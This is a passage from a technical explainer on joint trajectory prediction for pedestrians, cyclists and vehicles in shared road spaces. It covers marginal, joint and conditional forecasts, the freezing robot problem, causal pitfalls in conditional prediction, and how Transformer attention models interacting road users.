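# Joint trajectory prediction for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and what it shows about safety

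## The prediction task in shared spaces

Trajectory prediction in road traffic means estimating where pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles will be over the next few seconds from their past movement. Automated vehicles use these forecasts to choose a path and a speed, and roadside systems can use them to warn or advise drivers. Researchers call a road user whose movement a model forecasts an "agent". Pedestrians, cyclists and others without a protective body shell are called vulnerable road users. The simplest forecasting method assumes that all road users keep their present speed and heading. Most newer models are neural networks that learn from recorded traffic, and some of them forecast all the road users at a site together.

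A car in a roundabout is travelling at 25 km/h and nearing an exit with a crossing just beyond it. A pedestrian is walking towards the crossing from one side, and a cyclist is approaching from the other at 18 km/h. Both have priority over the car. Most likely the driver will slow down and the other two will cross. But the driver may not have seen the cyclist, the pedestrian may stop at the kerb to see what the car does, or the car may stay in the roundabout. Schlamp, Gerner and colleagues point out in *ROSA* (2026) that human drivers settle some of this by eye contact and body language, which an automated vehicle cannot use. Their system forecasts traffic at a real roundabout with priority crossings at every entry and exit.

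### Two meanings of "shared space"

Street designers use the term "shared space" narrowly. *Shared Space* (2011), a guidance note for street planners from the British Department for Transport, applied it to streets that reduce the dominance of motor vehicles and let everyone use the same area, with fewer of the fixed rules that a conventional layout implies. Designers may remove signs, signals or kerbs, and the note recommended a design speed of no more than 20 mph (32 km/h). Drivers then have to decide what to do largely from how the people around them behave. The approach is contested, and the note itself acknowledged that some disabled and older people feel apprehensive on such streets. In 2018 the government, in its Inclusive Transport Strategy, asked local authorities to pause level-surface schemes and suspended the note, according to CIHT's *Government calls for shared space pause*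 (2018), a news item from a British institution for highway professionals.

Forecasting researchers use the term "shared space" more loosely. Saleh (2022), in *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction for Real-Time Autonomous Systems via Context-Augmented Transformer Networks*, contrasts crowded places such as hallways and pavements, where pedestrians interact only with one another, with "urban traffic shared spaces", where they also meet cyclists and vehicles. In this wider sense, a shared space is any place where pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles cross paths without full separation. This includes the roundabout exit, even though it has conventional kerbs and markings. Research datasets cover both kinds of place. *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Pedestrian-Vehicle Mixed Environments* (2023), a review, lists a German street designed as shared space alongside ordinary urban intersections.

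The amount of interaction links the two senses. The Department for Transport described a scale of interaction. At one end, a pedestrian waits at a signal-controlled crossing, where pedestrian and driver both respond to the light rather than to each other. Near the other end, a pedestrian starts to cross in front of an approaching car, expecting it to slow. When no light determines who goes first, the forecast has to cover how the pedestrian and driver quickly settle it between themselves.

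### From sensors to a driving decision

Developers of automated vehicles usually split the work into three stages, which *Scene Transformer* (Ngiam, Caine and colleagues, 2021) lists as perception, motion prediction and planning. In the perception stage, cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) detect pedestrians and cyclists, and tracking software links successive detections into a path for each. The prediction model extends those paths into the future. Software called the planner then chooses the path and speed of the automated vehicle itself, known as the ego vehicle. It eliminates options that might lead to a collision and selects a safe one from the rest.

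The minimum input is a list of past positions, one pair of coordinates per time step, but most models take more. Schlamp and colleagues give theirs three seconds of history, with one entry a second for each road user's position, speed, acceleration along and across the direction of travel, heading, and class. One version also receives the exit that each vehicle intends to take, which a connected car could transmit from its navigation system. Other researchers use much shorter histories. Boekema, Martens and colleagues (2024), for example, use half a second, at ten entries a second, in *Multi-Class Trajectory Prediction in Urban Traffic Using the View-of-Delft Prediction Dataset*.

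Many models also use a detailed map of lanes, crossings and stop signs, typically covering the 50 to 100 metres around the vehicle. The benefit varies between models. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), reports that lane data cut VectorNet's distance error by 28% at three seconds, but reduced QCNet's error only from 0.82 to 0.78 metres. These maps are also expensive to keep up to date, and they help only when the vehicle can locate itself precisely.

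The output is a series of future positions for each road user, up to the horizon, the furthest moment the forecast covers. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses X for the past trajectories of everyone in the scene, M for the map and Y for the future trajectories. Training brings the model's probability distribution for Y, given X and M, as close as possible to the distribution in real traffic. Some models predict one path per road user, and others predict several, each with a probability. Another type of model divides the site into a grid and estimates how likely each cell is to be occupied.

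Errors in perception also affect prediction. Past paths from real sensors are noisy and have gaps, and Abdel Madjid and colleagues warn that models trained on the assumption of error-free observations perform worse on the road. The problem is greater for pedestrians. In a discussion of lidar's limits, the same survey gives the top detection score on KITTI, an older driving benchmark, as 56% for pedestrians and 93% for vehicles. Cameras make up part of the difference. If every sensor misses a pedestrian, the model has no past path to base a forecast on, and the planner doesn't account for that person.

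### Why several seconds matter

In five seconds, a cyclist at 5 m/s covers 25 metres and a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) covers about 69 metres. If the car brakes hard, at 6 m/s², it stops in about 16 metres (v²/2a) and 2.3 seconds (v/a). A one-second reaction delay before the brakes engage adds about 14 metres, so the car stops after about 30 metres and 3.3 seconds.

These figures also give a rough lower limit for a useful prediction horizon. For an emergency stop, the car has to start reacting while it is still 30 metres from the crossing, which it would otherwise reach in 2.2 seconds, so the forecast has to reach at least that far ahead. Braking at a gentler 2 m/s², which passengers and the people at the crossing would much prefer, takes about 62 metres including the delay and requires a forecast of 4.5 seconds. For the car in the roundabout, at 25 km/h, the same calculation gives 1.6 seconds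 for hard braking and 2.7 seconds for gentle braking.

Published horizons fall on both sides of these limits. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (Avineri, Gil and Aperstein, 2026) forecasts pedestrian movement 2.4 seconds ahead at an intersection with a 50 km/h limit. Under the assumptions above, that is just long enough for an emergency stop but far too short for a gentle one. The Delft study uses a horizon of three seconds, and Schlamp and colleagues use five. Longer horizons make prediction harder, because a cyclist who will be on the crossing in five seconds is still 25 metres away and has time to brake, turn off or speed up.

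### Marginal, joint and conditional forecasts

The scene at the exit can unfold in several distinct ways, which researchers call modes. The driver may give way to the cyclist, the driver may go first while the cyclist stops, or the car may stay in the roundabout and not cross the cyclist's path. A model that averaged over these modes might predict a path halfway between leaving and staying, which no driver takes.

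If we ignore the third mode and the pedestrian, a roadside system might predict a 70% chance that the driver gives way and a 30% chance that the driver continues. For the cyclist, it might predict a 70% chance of riding across and a 30% chance of stopping. These are marginal forecasts, meaning that each covers one road user's possible futures but not how they relate to those of the others. Both may be perfectly accurate. But multiplying them together, which assumes that the driver and cyclist decide independently, gives a 21% chance that both go and a 21% chance that both stop.

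A joint forecast gives a probability to each possible outcome for the whole scene. If the driver gives way exactly when the cyclist rides on, the correct joint forecast is 70% for "cyclist first", 30% for "car first", and 0% for a collision or a stand-off. Adding the joint probabilities gives the marginal forecasts, but the marginal forecasts alone are not enough to recover the joint one. With the pedestrian back in the scene and two options for each of the three road users, there are eight combinations, and the number doubles with every further road user. Ngiam and colleagues note that many of these cannot happen because the paths overlap.

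Konstantinidis and colleagues write that when separate forecasts place two vehicles in an intersection at the same moment, the automated vehicle may brake harder than it needs to, drive very cautiously, or carry out an unsafe plan based on false assumptions. Joint forecasting is harder to scale up to many road users, however, and *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), a review, treats the choice between joint and separate forecasting as a trade-off between reducing computation and keeping predictions consistent across the scene.

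Suppose the car at the exit is itself the automated vehicle. A probability that the car will give way does not help its planner, because the planner has to decide whether the car gives way. The planner needs forecasts of what the cyclist will do if the car slows down and if it does not. These are conditional forecasts, in which one road user's path is given and the model predicts the others'. In symbols, the marginal forecast for the cyclist is P(cyclist), the joint forecast is P(car, cyclist) and the conditional forecast is P(cyclist | car). The three-stage division of labour fails here because it puts prediction before planning, but, as Ngiam and colleagues argue, the plan can change the behaviour that the model has to predict.

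### How pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles differ

At a walking pace of about 1.4 m/s, a pedestrian covers 7 metres in five seconds but can stop or turn round within a step or two. A car goes much further in the same time, but its steering and the lane restrict it to a narrow band of paths. Cyclists fall between the two. *Investigating mixed traffic dynamics of pedestrians and non-motorized vehicles at urban intersections* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that non-motorised vehicles average around 3.5 m/s even in dense traffic, and that their riders prioritise passing quickly over avoiding collisions.

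Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians also use the road layout differently. In *Road User Specific Trajectory Prediction in Mixed Traffic Using Map Data*, Boekema, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) built these differences into their model's maps. For vehicles, the map links lanes only in the legal direction of travel. For cyclists, it also includes every lane in reverse, because cyclists in a city centre are often allowed to ride against the lane direction, or do so anyway. For pedestrians, the researchers added a set of possible headings radiating from the person and aligned with the nearest lane, plus a point for standing still. Most pedestrians in their Delft recordings walked along the road or stood still, while the minority who walked across it were the ones an approaching car would be at risk of hitting.

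Road users who are less constrained can still move in an orderly way. When Yu and colleagues filmed a busy intersection in Shenzhen from a drone, pedestrians kept to designated routes such as zebra crossings and formed lanes, while riders of non-motorised vehicles strayed from their expected paths. Avineri and colleagues cite earlier research which found that pedestrians' speed, their hesitation and the gaps they accept between cars also depend on whether a crossing is marked.

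Drivers speed, ignore stop signs and run red lights, and pedestrians cross where there is no crossing or stop in the middle to look at a phone, so a model also cannot reduce the set of futures it considers by assuming that everyone obeys the rules. Class labels are often coarse as well. *The IMPTC Dataset* (2023) divides vulnerable road users into pedestrians, cyclists, e-scooter riders, people with strollers and wheelchair users, but the label in Schlamp and colleagues' model only separates vehicles from vulnerable road users. The pedestrian and the cyclist at the exit therefore get the same label, and the model has to tell them apart by how they move.

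### Two ways of recording traffic

Models learn from recordings made either from a fixed or hovering position that takes in the whole site or from a vehicle driving through it. The inD dataset, which Avineri and colleagues use, comes from camera drones hovering at heights of up to 100 metres over four intersections without traffic lights in Aachen, Germany. It contains the paths of 13,599 road users, extracted from about ten hours of video at 25 frames a second, with positions accurate to around 10 centimetres. From that height, parked vehicles hide few people, and there is no test vehicle to influence how people behave. Permanent sensors can stay in place for longer and record more of the context. The IMPTC recordings, from an instrumented intersection, include weather, traffic-light signals and body poses as well as about 2,500 paths of vulnerable road users.

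Well-known datasets recorded from vehicles include nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo Open Motion. They contain hidden road users, interrupted tracks and detection errors. *Snapshot* (2024), a paper on pedestrian forecasting, considers these defects an advantage for training because a vehicle in operation faces them too. The sensors also move with the vehicle, so a parked car appears to move unless the software corrects for this. Papers usually plot both vehicle and overhead recordings as seen from above, so a figure alone does not show which kind was used.

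The limits of the on-board view affect which people end up in the data. In the View-of-Delft recordings, annotators labelled only what was in the front-facing camera's view; Boekema and colleagues later added lower-quality tracks that software had extracted from all-round lidar scans. The 2024 Delft study selected a road user as a forecasting target only if the vehicle had observed them throughout the history and future periods. This rule is reasonable because a test needs the true path for comparison, but it means that a cyclist who disappears behind a lorry halfway through is treated as part of the surroundings rather than as a target.

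A model trained on drone recordings has the opposite weakness. It has learned from scenes in which everyone is visible, but a bus may block the view of the cyclist from a car at the roundabout exit. One remedy is to give the car a wider view than its own sensors provide. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning*, describe vehicle and infrastructure cameras as complementary, since infrastructure cameras can watch a whole crossing and follow many people at once. Schlamp and colleagues suggest that live positions for their roundabout could come from roadside sensors or from connected cars that report what they detect by radio.

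## The theoretical case for modelling dependence between road users

Two events are independent if the probability that both happen equals the product of their separate probabilities. When road users meet, their movements are usually not independent, so multiplying their marginal forecasts does not give the joint forecast. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey, writes the marginal version as p(s₁)p(s₂)…p(sₙ) and the joint version as p(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), where sᵢ is the future path of road user i. For two road users, p(s₁, s₂) = p(s₁) p(s₂ | s₁), which equals p(s₁)p(s₂) only if knowing one path does not change the forecast of the other.

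Under the survey's definition, a marginal forecast for one road user may depend on everyone's past movement and on the map, but not on anyone else's future movement. This can be enough when two drivers brake for the same red light. They behave alike, but once the model has the colour of the light, one driver's braking adds little to the forecast of the other's. A marginal forecast is not enough for a driver and a cyclist who have yet to settle who goes first, because their past movement leaves the outcome open and what one does will largely determine what the other does.

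### Two worked examples

Suppose a car and a cyclist meet where their paths cross, and exactly one of them goes first, each with probability 0.5. The correct marginal forecast for each is then 0.5 for going and 0.5 for waiting. Multiplying these forecasts, as if the two choices were independent, gives a probability of 0.25 that both go and 0.25 that both wait, though neither outcome ever happens. A planner that used these figures would put the chance of a crash in a routine encounter at one in four.

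Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist while a pedestrian stands at the kerb ahead. The pedestrian steps out with probability 0.1. If the pedestrian does, the cyclist swerves into the car's path with probability 0.8. The cyclist's overall probability of swerving is 0.1, so it is only about 0.02 when the pedestrian stays put.

| Outcome | Assuming independence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
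| Pedestrian steps out and cyclist swerves | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Only the pedestrian steps out | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Only the cyclist swerves | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.81 | 0.88 |

If the driver could steer clear of either person but not both, assuming independence would understate the danger by a factor of eight. If either person alone would force the car to brake, the same assumption would give a braking probability of 0.19 instead of 0.12. Assuming independence can therefore make a planner not cautious enough or too cautious in the same scene, depending on what the car can do.

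The covariance of two events is the true probability that both happen minus the product of their separate probabilities. It is −0.25 for the car and cyclist both going, and +0.07 for the pedestrian and the swerving cyclist. Marginal forecasts alone cannot determine even its sign. If two events have probabilities p and q, the probability of both can be anywhere from the larger of 0 and p + q − 1 to the smaller of p and q. That range is 0 to 0.5 in the first example and 0 to 0.1 in the second.

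Dependence makes no difference to some questions. If the ego vehicle's path is fixed and nobody reacts to it, the chance of hitting the cyclist depends only on the cyclist's marginal forecast. The expected number of people hit is the sum of each person's probability of being hit, however strongly the events are linked. Dependence matters when how bad an outcome is depends on a combination of movements, or when others respond to the ego vehicle.

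Trained models do make errors like the one in the first example. In *MotionLM*, Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) compared two versions of a forecasting model from Waymo, the automated-driving company, on pairs of road users labelled as interacting. Only one version let the two forecasts respond to each other as they unfolded. Forecasts overlapped in space at a rate of 0.0292 with the responses and 0.0404 without them, which is 38% higher. In one scene, the version without responses sent a turning vehicle through a crossing pedestrian. A low overlap rate does not show that forecasts are accurate, since a model that predicted that everyone would stop would also score well. Removing the responses also changes the marginal forecasts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dependence. *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) describes a stricter comparison that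 starts from one joint forecast and breaks only the pairing between the automated vehicle and the traffic.

### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a failure of robots that move through crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops. People get through such crowds all the time, so a path usually exists.

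One plausible culprit is uncertainty. Each person's forecast position spreads out over time, and eventually the possible positions cover the whole floor. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that this cannot be the full explanation. The planner in his analysis chooses the robot path f_R with the lowest expected cost,

J(f_R) = ∫ c(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ) p(f₁, …, fₙ | z) df,

where f₁ to fₙ are the people's paths, z is what the robot has observed, and the cost c rises with the length of the route and with collisions. Suppose that the robot has a perfect forecast of everyone's path. The integral then reduces to the cost of threading a route between n known paths. As more people enter a room of fixed size, their paths fill the space and the cheapest route becomes ever more expensive. Adding uncertainty back can only make this worse, because it spreads the people over more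 of the floor. More accurate forecasts of individuals therefore put off freezing until the crowd is denser, but do not prevent it.

This conclusion assumes that people's paths stay the same whatever the robot does, but people in a real crowd make room. Trautman shows a recording in which people walking shoulder to shoulder move apart once they notice someone coming the other way. A robot that treats their current paths as fixed has to go all the way round the group, while one that models this behaviour can head for a gap that has not opened yet.

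His remedy was to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and forecast everyone jointly. The model multiplies together separate forecasts for each person and the robot, then multiplies the result by a factor of 1 − α exp(−d²/2h²) for every pair at every time step. Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how far apart they tend to stay and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. When the two are far apart, the factor is close to 1 and has little effect. If α is 0.99, each time step at which two paths coincide cuts the weight of that combination of paths to a hundredth. The robot follows its own path from the most probable combination.

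Trautman tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, over 488 runs. At densities near one person per square metre, the fullest version of the joint model, which also allowed for people heading to several food counters in turn, performed about as well as human operators steering the robot remotely. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, so freezing can be a safety problem as well as a nuisance. In one run, a robot that did not expect people to make room swung so far out of their way that it hit a wall.

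However, a cafeteria robot moves at walking pace, and its mistakes do little harm. At a pedestrian crossing, waiting is usually the safe choice and often legally required. The argument applies best to places where a gap may never open unless someone makes one, such as a lane merge in dense traffic. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, restate it for cars, arguing that a forecast made without regard to the ego vehicle's plan implicitly assumes that nobody will react to that vehicle, and that greater accuracy cannot correct this. In their simulations, forecasts conditioned on the plan helped with lane changes but made almost no difference in a broader set of hard scenarios.

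### Exponential growth of modes

If each of N road users has K modes, a scene has up to K^N combinations, as *Multiple Futures Prediction* (2019) noted. With six modes each, two road users have 36 combinations, eight have about 1.7 million, and twelve have more than two billion. Forecasting each road user separately leaves the planner to consider these combinations itself. *ScePT* (2022) therefore argues for joint forecasting, with a small set of scene modes that represents the important possibilities.

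Many models now produce such a set directly. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), for example, describes a driving system that gives its planner a fixed number of scene modes, each with a probability. Other models start from separate forecasts. *JAM* (2025) describes earlier methods that select K joint futures from the K² pairs of forecasts for two road users, and introduces a method that uses the separate forecasts as proposals for a joint model. Ngiam and colleagues found that a joint model could compete with a marginal one without the exponential number of combinations they had thought it might need. However, their joint model became less accurate as the number of road users to forecast rose, while the marginal model's accuracy held steady.

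Three unrelated encounters at one junction, each with two possible outcomes, make eight possible scenes. A model limited to predicting six must leave out at least two, and a scene left out as unlikely may be the dangerous one.

Another approach is to build the future one step at a time, so that the model never has to list the combinations. Seff and colleagues write the probability of a whole scene as

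p(A₁, …, A_T | S) = ∏ₜ ∏ₙ p(aₜⁿ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, S),

where S is the present scene, aₜⁿ is the move of road user n at step t, and Aₜ is the set of everyone's moves at that step. The model draws a move for each road user, shows all the moves to everyone, and repeats. Within a step, the road users choose independently. With steps of half a second this is a reasonable approximation, since a driver generally needs at least that long to lift off the accelerator when a vehicle ahead brakes. Over several steps, the responses build up into dependence between whole paths. The researchers drew up to 512 scenes from each copy of the model and grouped them into six modes, although 32 scenes were enough to beat the previous best result on their main benchmark. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) applies the same step-by-step factorisation to eight road users.

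Most road users in a busy scene affect only a few of the others, which also makes their dependence easier to model. To make the joint distribution easier to learn, the model in *FJMP* (2022) learns a graph of who influences whom and forecasts each road user after those who influence them.

*Prediction-Driven Motion Planning* (2025) reports that drawing steps in sequence makes forecasts slow, and that working out everyone's response to a given path can take a lot of computation in dense traffic. The exponential growth is therefore a reason to approximate the joint distribution, but it does not justify assuming independence, which is itself an approximation and, as the worked examples show, can be a bad one.

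### Overconfidence that others will yield

A planner that expects people to make room may plan a path through space they do not clear. Trautman himself warned that a forecast in which everyone gives way to the robot produces an obnoxious robot that may also be dangerous. He preferred a joint model in which neither side has priority. He argued that as the robot approaches someone who is not moving aside, the evidence would outweigh the model's initial expectation and the robot would go round.

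A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 30 metres to stop. If a cyclist's intention becomes clear only when the car is closer than that, the corrected forecast comes too late for braking to prevent a collision. The planner has to keep a safe alternative open until the intention is clear.

Recent systems try to measure whether others are cooperating. The system in *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with marginal forecasts and repeatedly adjusts the probability of each road user's possible paths to account for everyone else's. It then compares each road user's observed movement with the adjusted and marginal forecasts, and uses Bayes' rule to update its confidence in the adjustment. Suppose confidence starts at 0.5 and a cyclist moves in a way that was four times as likely under the marginal forecast. Confidence falls to 0.2, and after a second such observation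 to about 0.06. As confidence falls, the system adjusts less, until it is planning around the marginal forecasts again.

The researchers regard this fallback as the conservative choice, and it is conservative in that it does not rely on others making room for the ego vehicle. But marginal forecasts can also understate the chance that two hazards occur together, as with the pedestrian and the swerving cyclist, so using them does not always add caution.

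Overconfidence can also arise when the plan changes after the forecast. A forecast of how people will respond to a gentle lane change may not hold for an abrupt one. *INTERACT*, by Distelzweig and colleagues, forecasts responses to five rough plans, refines each plan, and penalises refinements that stray far from the original. Without the penalty, the simulated car made more progress on the hard scenarios, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 points. The planner had in effect exploited responses forecast for a different manoeuvre.

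### Observing and intervening

Even a perfect joint forecast can leave out how other road users will respond to the car, which is what a planner most needs to know. In the earlier example, the car and the cyclist each go first half the time. This could be because drivers decide at random and cyclists adapt, or because cyclists decide at random and drivers adapt. Recordings that show only who went first would look the same in both cases. But if a planner always sends the car first, the cyclist will always wait in the first case, and will go at the same time as the car half the time in the second.

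In both cases, the conditional probability P(cyclist waits | car goes) is 1. Causal theory distinguishes this from P(cyclist waits | do(car goes)), where "do" means that someone sets the car's action from outside instead of letting it respond to the cyclist. That probability is 1 if the cyclist adapts to the car and 0.5 if the driver adapts to the cyclist. A conditional forecast learned from recordings estimates P(cyclist waits | car goes), but a planner choosing whether to go needs P(cyclist waits | do(car goes)).

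*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) illustrates the risk of planning with conditional forecasts. In its example, an automated car at a roundabout plans to push in front of a human driver who has priority. The conditional forecast gives a probability of 1.0 that the driver will yield, but the true probability under intervention is 0.7. The planner therefore misses a 30% chance that the driver will try to pass first.

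They also simulated two cars, each 15 metres from a collision point. The human-driven car was travelling at 8 m/s and the automated car at 5 m/s, so the human driver would normally go first. The automated car's plan was to accelerate hard anyway. According to the conditional distribution, the human driver always yielded and the cars never collided. When the researchers instead made the automated car accelerate, the human driver sometimes did not yield, and otherwise began braking much later than the conditional distribution implied. Conditioning on the plan had in effect given the simulated driver advance knowledge of it.

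Conditional models are common. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes several, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues train a more recent one in *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2025).

Tang and colleagues looked for the problem in real data by testing Trajectron++, an established forecasting model, on the nuScenes recordings. They split the ego vehicle's next six seconds into three parts and measured how much knowing each part improved the forecast of other road users in the first two seconds. The last four seconds supplied nearly 40% of the improvement in average distance error, although they should have contributed nothing, because people cannot react to something that has not happened yet. The absolute amounts were tiny, about a centimetre on average, and varied widely between scenes. The researchers note, however, that highly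 interactive scenes, where the bias would matter, are a small part of traffic.

Blocking the leak left the best-of-six distance error unchanged at 1.61 metres. But the model's improvement over an unconditioned model fell from 13.4% to 4.8% when scored by how much probability it had given to the actual path. A ranking based on that score would favour the flawed version. Tang and colleagues argue that this bias is built into accuracy tests on recordings, because the recorded drivers were also reacting to the people around them.

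Step-by-step models offer a partial answer. The developer fixes the ego vehicle's moves and lets the other road users respond at each step to what has happened so far. Seff and colleagues compared this with a version that was given the ego vehicle's whole future path. That version improved on marginal forecasts by 8.2% on the main ranking measure, against 3.7% for the step-by-step version, but the researchers judged that many of its forecasts would be nonsensical as reactions. They give the example of an automated car stopped behind another car. In recordings, the rear car usually moves off when the front car does, so a model given the automated car's plan to drive forward will tend to predict that the front car will move out of the way. In reality, the plan would not make the front car move, and the automated car would run into it.

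*INTERACT* does the same, replacing the ego vehicle's simulated moves with its planned ones. The paper calls this "exact conditioning", but the procedure is closer to an intervention, because true conditioning would also revise the forecast of other road users' earlier moves to fit the ego vehicle's later ones.

Hidden common causes can remain even when a model keeps events in the right order. If a cyclist waves a driver on, the recording may show only that the car went and the cyclist then waited. A model trained on many such encounters could learn that cyclists wait when a car goes, and apply this to a cyclist who has not waved. Seff and colleagues therefore do not claim that their model captures causal relationships.

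Recordings also contain few examples of the plans that matter most here, such as a car forcing its way into a roundabout, so the model's forecast of how people will respond to such a plan may be little more than a guess. Tang and colleagues recommend adding a detector for plans unlike those in the training data, so that the planner does not choose a manoeuvre because the model has wrongly predicted how people will respond.

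## How a Transformer forecasts all road users together

A Transformer is a neural network that represents its input as a collection of vectors (lists of numbers) and passes information between them through an operation called attention. Researchers first used it on text, where a vector stands for a word or part of a word. In traffic forecasting, a vector usually stands for one road user at one moment. The number of vectors can change between scenes, which suits a roundabout that may hold three people now and twenty a minute later. Another advantage is that the order in which the software lists the road users need not affect the result.

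Whether a Transformer forecasts road users jointly depends on how the decoder, the last part of the network, generates future paths, and on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Attention alone is not enough, because a Transformer can combine everyone's past movement and still forecast each road user separately.

### Turning road users into vectors

Suppose the cyclist near the roundabout exit is 12 metres east and 4 metres south of the centre, riding north at 5 m/s. The software records the position, speed, heading, class and time step as numbers, and a small neural network converts them into a longer vector, which has 256 entries in the standard version of Scene Transformer. The same cyclist one second earlier gets a separate vector. Ngiam and colleagues also include each road user's length, width and height. The class is a row of zeros with a one in the slot for "cyclist",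 which avoids representing the classes as points on a scale.

Scene Transformer has vectors for future moments too. They start blank except for the time and a flag marking them as hidden, and the network fills them in. To get a conditional forecast, a developer reveals the ego vehicle's planned path, or only its destination, and leaves everyone else's future hidden. The same trained model handles all of these cases.

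This design has to handle gaps in the data. If a lorry blocks the recording vehicle's view of a cyclist three seconds into the future, the cyclist has no recorded position at that moment. If the input showed which future steps were missing, the model would have a clue about where the cyclist was going. Ngiam and colleagues therefore also mark missing steps as hidden.

Scene Transformer turns the map into vectors in a similar way. It takes up to 20,000 points along lanes and other road features, cuts long lines into pieces of at most 20 points, and makes one vector from each piece. Traffic lights get a vector for every time step because they change. Schlamp and colleagues don't use a map. Their model covers a single roundabout, so it can learn the layout from the paths people take.

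### How attention works

The network multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information matters to a road user, the key encodes what kind a vector contains, and the value is the information that the vector passes on. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer, gives the formula

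Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V,

where Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the number of entries in each key. For a single road user, the network takes the dot product of its query with each key, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. It divides by √d_k to get a score for each neighbour. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1.

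Suppose the car at the exit has scores of 2.0 for the cyclist, 0.5 for the pedestrian and −1.0 for a car behind. The exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 9.41. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. The network multiplies each neighbour's value by its weight, adds the results together, and adds this sum to the car's existing vector. (In practice the car's own vector also gets a score.)

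Dividing by √d_k matters because dot products tend to grow with the number of entries in the vectors. With 64 entries, the divisor is 8. Without it, the scores in this example would be 16, 4 and −8, and the cyclist would get more than 99.99% of the weight. This would also be hard to correct in training, since small changes in the scores would barely alter the weights.

A full model stacks many layers, each of which runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel with different matrices. Scene Transformer has four heads in each layer. Stacking layers lets information travel indirectly. For example, if the pedestrian's movement changes the cyclist's vector in one layer, the cyclist's vector can pass that information to the car's vector in the next.

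### Why a high weight does not prove influence

The weight of 0.79 is only the cyclist's share in one sum, in one head of one layer, so it does not necessarily mean that the cyclist determines most of what the driver does. The value it multiplies may be close to zero, later layers may cancel its effect, and some of the information that comes from the cyclist may be about the pedestrian.

Even when the forecast depends on the cyclist, the driver may not be reacting to the cyclist. Suppose a pedestrian hears an ambulance that the car's sensors have not detected, and stops at the kerb. The pedestrian's behaviour helps to predict that drivers will stop, but they stop because of the ambulance. The direction of influence can also be wrong, as with the queuing cars in the previous section.

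*AgentFormer* (Yuan, Weng and colleagues, 2021) shows the attention weights its model used to forecast one pedestrian. The weights were high at the moments when neighbours turned. Looking at the weights helps check where the model gets its information. Changing a neighbour's path in the input and running the model again is a better test of whether the forecast depends on that neighbour. Neither method shows whether the real pedestrian would have reacted to the change.

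Distance is also an unreliable guide to influence, because two road users can affect each other unequally. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Heterogeneous Interaction Modeling With Reduced Accumulated Error for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction*, give an example in which two pedestrians change direction early to avoid a cyclist, who hardly adjusts to them. Attention can at least represent this difference, because a pedestrian's query combined with the cyclist's key gives a different score from the cyclist's query combined with the pedestrian's key.

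### Splitting attention between time and road users

With 20 road users and 3 time steps there are 60 vectors. If every vector attends to every vector, including itself, the network computes 60² = 3,600 links. Schlamp and colleagues cut this number with a mask that limits each vector to the same road user at all time steps and to all road users at the same time step. That leaves 3 + 20 − 1 = 22 links per vector, since the vector itself belongs to both groups, and 60 × 22 = 1,320 in total. For N road users and s time steps, the number is N·s·(N + s − 1). (Their paper prints N × s + s, which does not match the mask it describes.)

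Scene Transformer's largest input has 128 road users and 91 time steps, or 11,648 vectors. Full attention would need about 136 million links in each layer. Ngiam and colleagues instead alternate between layers that connect each road user's own time steps and layers that connect different road users at the same time step. Together, one layer of each kind needs about 2.6 million links, and the saving grows with the size of the scene. On a V100 graphics processor, a forecast took 52 milliseconds for 32 road users and 175 milliseconds for 128.

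With split attention, information about where the cyclist was two seconds ago can reach the car's present vector only through the cyclist's present vector or the car's own vector from two seconds ago. Yuan and colleagues argue that this can lose information needed for the forecast, so AgentFormer connects all road users at all time steps directly. In their tests, these direct connections worked better than handling time and road users in separate modules.

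Ngiam and colleagues found the opposite. When they replaced split attention with full attention, the average error on one dataset rose from 0.609 to 0.639 metres, and the model needed more computation. The results may differ because the two models keep track of identity differently. In Scene Transformer, two cars have identical blank vectors for the same future moment, and full attention cannot match each vector to its car. Attention along one road user's own time steps solves this problem. AgentFormer instead uses one set of query and key matrices for links within a road user's own path and another set for links to everyone else. So the two results do not settle whether full or split attention is better in general.

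### Five ways of producing joint futures

After the network encodes the scene, a decoder turns the encoding into future positions. The simplest decoder outputs one path per road user. Researchers have taken five main approaches to representing several ways the scene could unfold.

Scene Transformer makes six copies of the encoded scene and labels each with a different number. Further attention layers then process each copy separately to produce one future for all road users. In one future, the cyclist might go first while the car slows down; in another, the car might go first while the cyclist waits. The network also assigns a probability to each future. It produces all six in one pass, but the number of futures is fixed in advance.

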